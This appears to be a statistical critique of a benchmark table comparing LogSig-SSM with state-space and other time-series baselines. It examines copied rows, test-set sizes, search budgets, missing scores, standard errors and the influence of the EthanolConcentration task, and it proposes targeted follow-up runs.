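Nine of the rows in Oury and colleagues' table, including the D-LinOSS row, exactly match those in *Learning to Dissipate Energy in Oscillatory State-Space Models* (Boyer, Rusch and Rus, 2025). Boyer, Rusch and Rus ran only their own model, D-LinOSS. They copied the results for seven baselines from the 2024 paper and for two more from the LinOSS paper, as they acknowledge.

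It also helps to check for missing rows. S6, a simpler relative of Mamba, is in Boyer and colleagues' table but not in the new one. Its average was 62.0, so leaving it out does not change the ranking near the top. LrcSSM is also missing, which could matter more. In *Faithful Embeddings of Irregular and Asynchronous Data for Online Log-NCDEs*, Walker, Bloch and colleagues (2026) name it among recent models that score higher on these tasks than the ones they tested, the best of which averaged 64.3.

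### Checking the test sets from the decimals

The 2024 protocol puts 15% of each dataset in the test set, rounded up. EthanolConcentration has 524 series, so its test set has 79. EigenWorms has 236 without duplicates, so its test set has 36. An appendix by Oury and colleagues supports these sizes. Each Heartbeat token contains 1,891 numbers, which they put at 6.6 times the number of training series. That implies about 287 training series and about 61 test series.

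The scores allow a stricter check. An average accuracy over five test sets of 36 series must be a multiple of 1/180, or about 0.56 percentage points. In nine baseline rows, including D-LinOSS, all 54 scores across the six tasks fit the expected test sizes.

The three rows with one seed (TS2Vec, MOMENT and TSPulse) don't fit the same test sets as the other rows. TS2Vec's score on EigenWorms is 84.7, but the nearest possible scores on 36 series are 83.3 and 86.1. The archive's original test set for EigenWorms has 131 series, and 111 correct answers out of 131 is 84.7%. All 17 scores in these rows fit the archive's original test sets, so these models were almost certainly tested on a different split from the others.

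RFormer, a Transformer that also uses signatures, has a standard deviation of 0.0 on EigenWorms. With 36 test series, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 2.8 points, so a standard deviation near zero requires all five runs to have the same score. Their average would then equal that score, but the reported average of 90.3 is not a possible score on 36 series, so this row probably also comes from other test sets.

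Five of LogSig-SSM's own six scores don't fit the expected sizes either. A likely explanation is that the code calculates accuracy for each batch and then averages the batches. With the protocol's batch size of 32, the 36 EigenWorms series form one batch of 32 and one of 4. If the code averages those two accuracies, scores over five runs are multiples of 1/320. All ten EigenWorms averages that Oury and colleagues report from their own runs fit this pattern, and so does the copied Mamba score of 70.9.

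This would give the last four series as much weight as the other 32 combined. It shouldn't favour LogSig-SSM if the order of the series is random, but it would make the sampling error on EigenWorms about 1.6 times as large. Anyone with the saved predictions can check this without any training.

### What each search received

| Model | Configurations tried per task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
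| Mamba | 1,458 | 58.6 |
| Log-NCDE | 1,296 | 64.3 |
| BD-SLiCE | None (Log-NCDE's settings) | 64.0 |
| D-LinOSS | 162 | 68.0 |
| LogSig-SSM | 200, possibly 300 | 71.7 |

The 2024 paper proposed Log-NCDE. BD-SLiCE, which is not in Oury and colleagues' table, replaces part of Log-NCDE with a simpler linear calculation. BD-SLiCE trailed Log-NCDE by only 0.3 points with borrowed settings, so its own hyperparameter search might easily have put it ahead.

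Boyer and colleagues trained each of D-LinOSS's 162 configurations with five seeds and reported the average test accuracy of the best. They don't say whether they picked the best by validation or test scores. They had also used test accuracy to choose among 16 ways of setting the initial weights, trying each with 16 configurations on SCP1, Heartbeat and MotorImagery. Any resulting bias favours D-LinOSS, so it can't explain LogSig-SSM's lead.

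Oury and colleagues used an adaptive search for LogSig-SSM. The first 100 trials varied the tokeniser with a small Mamba network behind it. The next 100 varied the Mamba network and made smaller changes to the tokeniser. They argue that the comparison with the earlier Mamba search is fair because both searches covered the same Mamba settings.

The appendices don't state which data were used to score the trials in this search, although the protocol the authors follow uses validation accuracy. The configuration chosen for SCP2 has an expansion factor (a width setting inside Mamba) of 3, but the listed options are 1, 2 and 4, so the search space was probably a little larger than described. To compare depths, the authors also ran a fresh 100-trial search of the tokeniser at each depth. The depth-two result in that comparison is also the one in the main table, so the total may be 300 trials.

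The search budgets were similar, with 200 trials for LogSig-SSM and 162 configurations for D-LinOSS. The one-sided rule for unequal budgets is still of little use here, because the models have different hyperparameters and one search was adaptive while the other used a fixed grid.

### Whether anyone retuned Mamba

In a second table, Oury and colleagues measure what the tokeniser adds. The table starts with Mamba on the raw series at 58.6 and ends with LogSig-SSM at 71.7, a gain of 13.1 points. According to the caption, every variant had the same 200-trial search.

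The raw Mamba row, however, is identical to the 2024 row in all six averages and all six standard deviations, including 70.9 ± 15.8 on EigenWorms. It looks copied, because a new search and 30 new training runs would almost never reproduce twelve numbers to the first decimal. The 13.1-point gain therefore includes any difference between the two groups' code and searches, as well as the effect of the tokeniser.

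The other rows of that table are better evidence because they appear to be new runs with the same budget. The best alternative tokeniser, wavelet scattering, which describes each window by its frequencies, reached 67.6. The log-signature scored 4.1 points higher.

### Empty cells

The table marks the EigenWorms results for the Transformer and TSPulse as missing, but it lists their five-task averages in the same column as the other models' six-task averages. EigenWorms is an easy task for most models, so leaving it out lowers an average.

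| Model | Printed average | Average on the five shared tasks |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | 61.8 | 58.0 |
| Transformer | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| Mamba | 58.6 | 56.1 |
| TSPulse | 57.5 | 57.5 |

The Transformer's average is 2.8 points below S5's in the printed column but 1.0 point above it on the shared tasks. Among all sixteen models, it rises from fourteenth place to eighth when ranked on the shared tasks. To match S5 over six tasks, it would need to score 371.0 − 294.9 = 76.1 on EigenWorms. All but two of the models with an EigenWorms result score higher than that.

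The Transformer's missing EigenWorms score can't affect first place. The Transformer would need 430.3 − 294.9 = 135.4 on EigenWorms to match LogSig-SSM, and the maximum is 100. The table's rank column counts missing entries as last, which lowers the Transformer's standing a second time.

### How much of the gaps could be noise

With five runs per task, the standard error of the difference between two six-task averages is

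√(Σ(s₁² + s₂²)/5) / 6

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard deviations on a task and the sum covers all six tasks. This assumes that the runs are independent.

The squared standard deviations add up to 52.9 for D-LinOSS and 144.0 for LinOSS-IM. The standard error of the difference is √(196.9/5)/6 = 1.05 points, while D-LinOSS leads by 0.2 points, so these results can't show which of the two is better.

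For LogSig-SSM, the sum is 178.2, so the standard error of its lead over D-LinOSS is √(231.1/5)/6 = 1.13 points. The 95% confidence interval for the 3.7-point lead is about 1.3 to 6.1, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance in these runs.

But almost all of the lead comes from EthanolConcentration. Without that task, LogSig-SSM averages 75.8 and D-LinOSS 75.7, with a standard error of 1.2 for the difference. Each model scores higher on three of the six tasks. If the six tasks were a random sample of possible tasks, the interval for the average lead would run from −5.5 to 12.9, so the table is weak evidence of how the models would compare on a seventh dataset.

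These standard errors are probably a little too small. D-LinOSS's 29.9 on EthanolConcentration means 118 correct answers over five test sets of 79. The standard deviation is smallest when those are split as evenly as possible, into 24, 24, 24, 23 and 23. It is then 0.69 points when dividing by n − 1 and 0.62 when dividing by n. The printed value is 0.6, so the software must have divided by n. Correcting this for both oscillator models raises the 1.05 standard error to 1.17. The five splits also draw on the same few hundred series, so the uncertainty about new data is larger still.

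In their 2026 experiments, Walker and colleagues randomly removed part of the input and kept each model's old settings. The results give a rough guide for comparing separate sets of runs. S5 averaged 63.4 with 30% of the input missing, compared with the copied 61.8 for the full input. Mamba averaged 60.6 with 70% missing, compared with the copied 58.6 for the full input. Removing data may occasionally help by shortening the series, but noise is a simpler explanation. Either way, gaps of about 2 points between copied and new rows are weak evidence about architecture.

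### The task that decides the result

EthanolConcentration accounts for 3.6 of the 3.7 points, so D-LinOSS's score there matters more than any other baseline score in the table. There are two reasons to doubt that score.

First, the spread of D-LinOSS's scores is narrow. Even the scores of a model with a constant error rate would vary by about 5 points between random test sets of 79 series, but D-LinOSS's varied by 0.6. LinOSS-IM has the same average and spread. The runs may have shared a test set, or something else may have made them nearly identical.

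Second, the search may have been too narrow. D-LinOSS's chosen learning rate on this task was 0.00001, the lowest in its grid. LRU and S5, two other state-space models that did no better than guessing on the task, also ended up at the lowest rate, so even lower rates might have worked better. It is also possible that no configuration learned much and that the choice between them was mostly luck. LogSig-SSM's best rate was 0.001, the highest in its range, so a wider search might have helped it as well.

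The new model's score on this task depends heavily on its search. With the tokeniser set by a simple rule instead of the search, the score fell from 51.4 to 32.3, only 2.4 points above D-LinOSS. This task accounts for 3.2 of the 7.7 points the search added to the six-task average. Without those 7.7 points, the model would be seventh in the table.

The rule-based version keeps the Mamba configuration found by the full search, although the paper calls this version search-free. The reused configuration could help because it suits each dataset, or hurt because the search chose it for other tokeniser settings.

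Depth-two log-signatures don't seem necessary for the high score either. With its own search, the depth-one version reached 51.0 on EthanolConcentration, and wavelet scattering reached 53.5. Oury and colleagues acknowledge that the depth-two terms make no difference on this task. The benefit may come from summarising windows of a suitable length, which other architectures could also do.

Across all six tasks, depth two beat depth one by 2.3 points, mostly because of EigenWorms, SCP1 and SCP2. The standard error of that difference is 1.5 points if the runs are independent, so the advantage is plausible but not established. A paired test on the individual scores might settle the question, because both versions probably used the same five splits and pairing would remove some of the noise.

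### What the table supports and which runs would settle the rest

The table supports the claim that the tuned LogSig-SSM does better on these tasks than the six baselines from the 2024 paper, as that paper tuned them. It leads the best of them, Log-NCDE, by 7.4 points, or by 5.5 without EthanolConcentration. The memory saving is also convincing. On EigenWorms, LogSig-SSM used 362 MB and Mamba used 13,486 MB on the same type of graphics card, a difference far too large for noise or modest changes in settings to explain.

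LogSig-SSM's lead over D-LinOSS depends on one doubtful baseline score, so the table doesn't establish that LogSig-SSM is the better architecture. It also doesn't show how much the tokeniser adds to Mamba or whether depth two is worth using. A few targeted experiments would answer these questions without rerunning all fifteen baselines.

| Open question | Extra training runs | How to read the result |
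|---|---|---|
| Did the new model's code calculate accuracy in the usual way? | None, if the predictions still exist | Recalculate each score over the whole test set |
| Does the lead over D-LinOSS hold? | 5 with its published settings on EthanolConcentration, then 200 search trials and 5 final runs | D-LinOSS needs more than 52.0 there to overtake LogSig-SSM on average |
| How much does the tokeniser add to Mamba? | 30: the published Mamba settings on six tasks and five splits | An average near 58.6 would support the gain of 13.1 points |
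| Does depth two help? | None if a paired test is clear, otherwise about 156 | Check whether the interval for the gain excludes zero |

D-LinOSS would break even at 52.0 (430.3 − 378.3) if its other five scores stayed the same. The new search should include both lower and higher learning rates and choose settings by validation accuracy, and the final runs should use the same five splits as LogSig-SSM. LogSig-SSM's lead on these six tasks is much more secure if D-LinOSS still scores around 30, but the two models are too close to separate if it reaches the high forties.

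Thirty runs are enough for a first check of Mamba because the 2024 search was already large. If the new average differs from 58.6 by much more than the noise, a 200-trial search is worth running.

The 156 runs would increase the number of splits at each depth from five to 18 on all six tasks, which would give about an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 2.3 points. The appendix gives tokenisation times as a percentage of one training run, which implies that a run takes roughly two minutes. All 156 would therefore take about five hours on one card.
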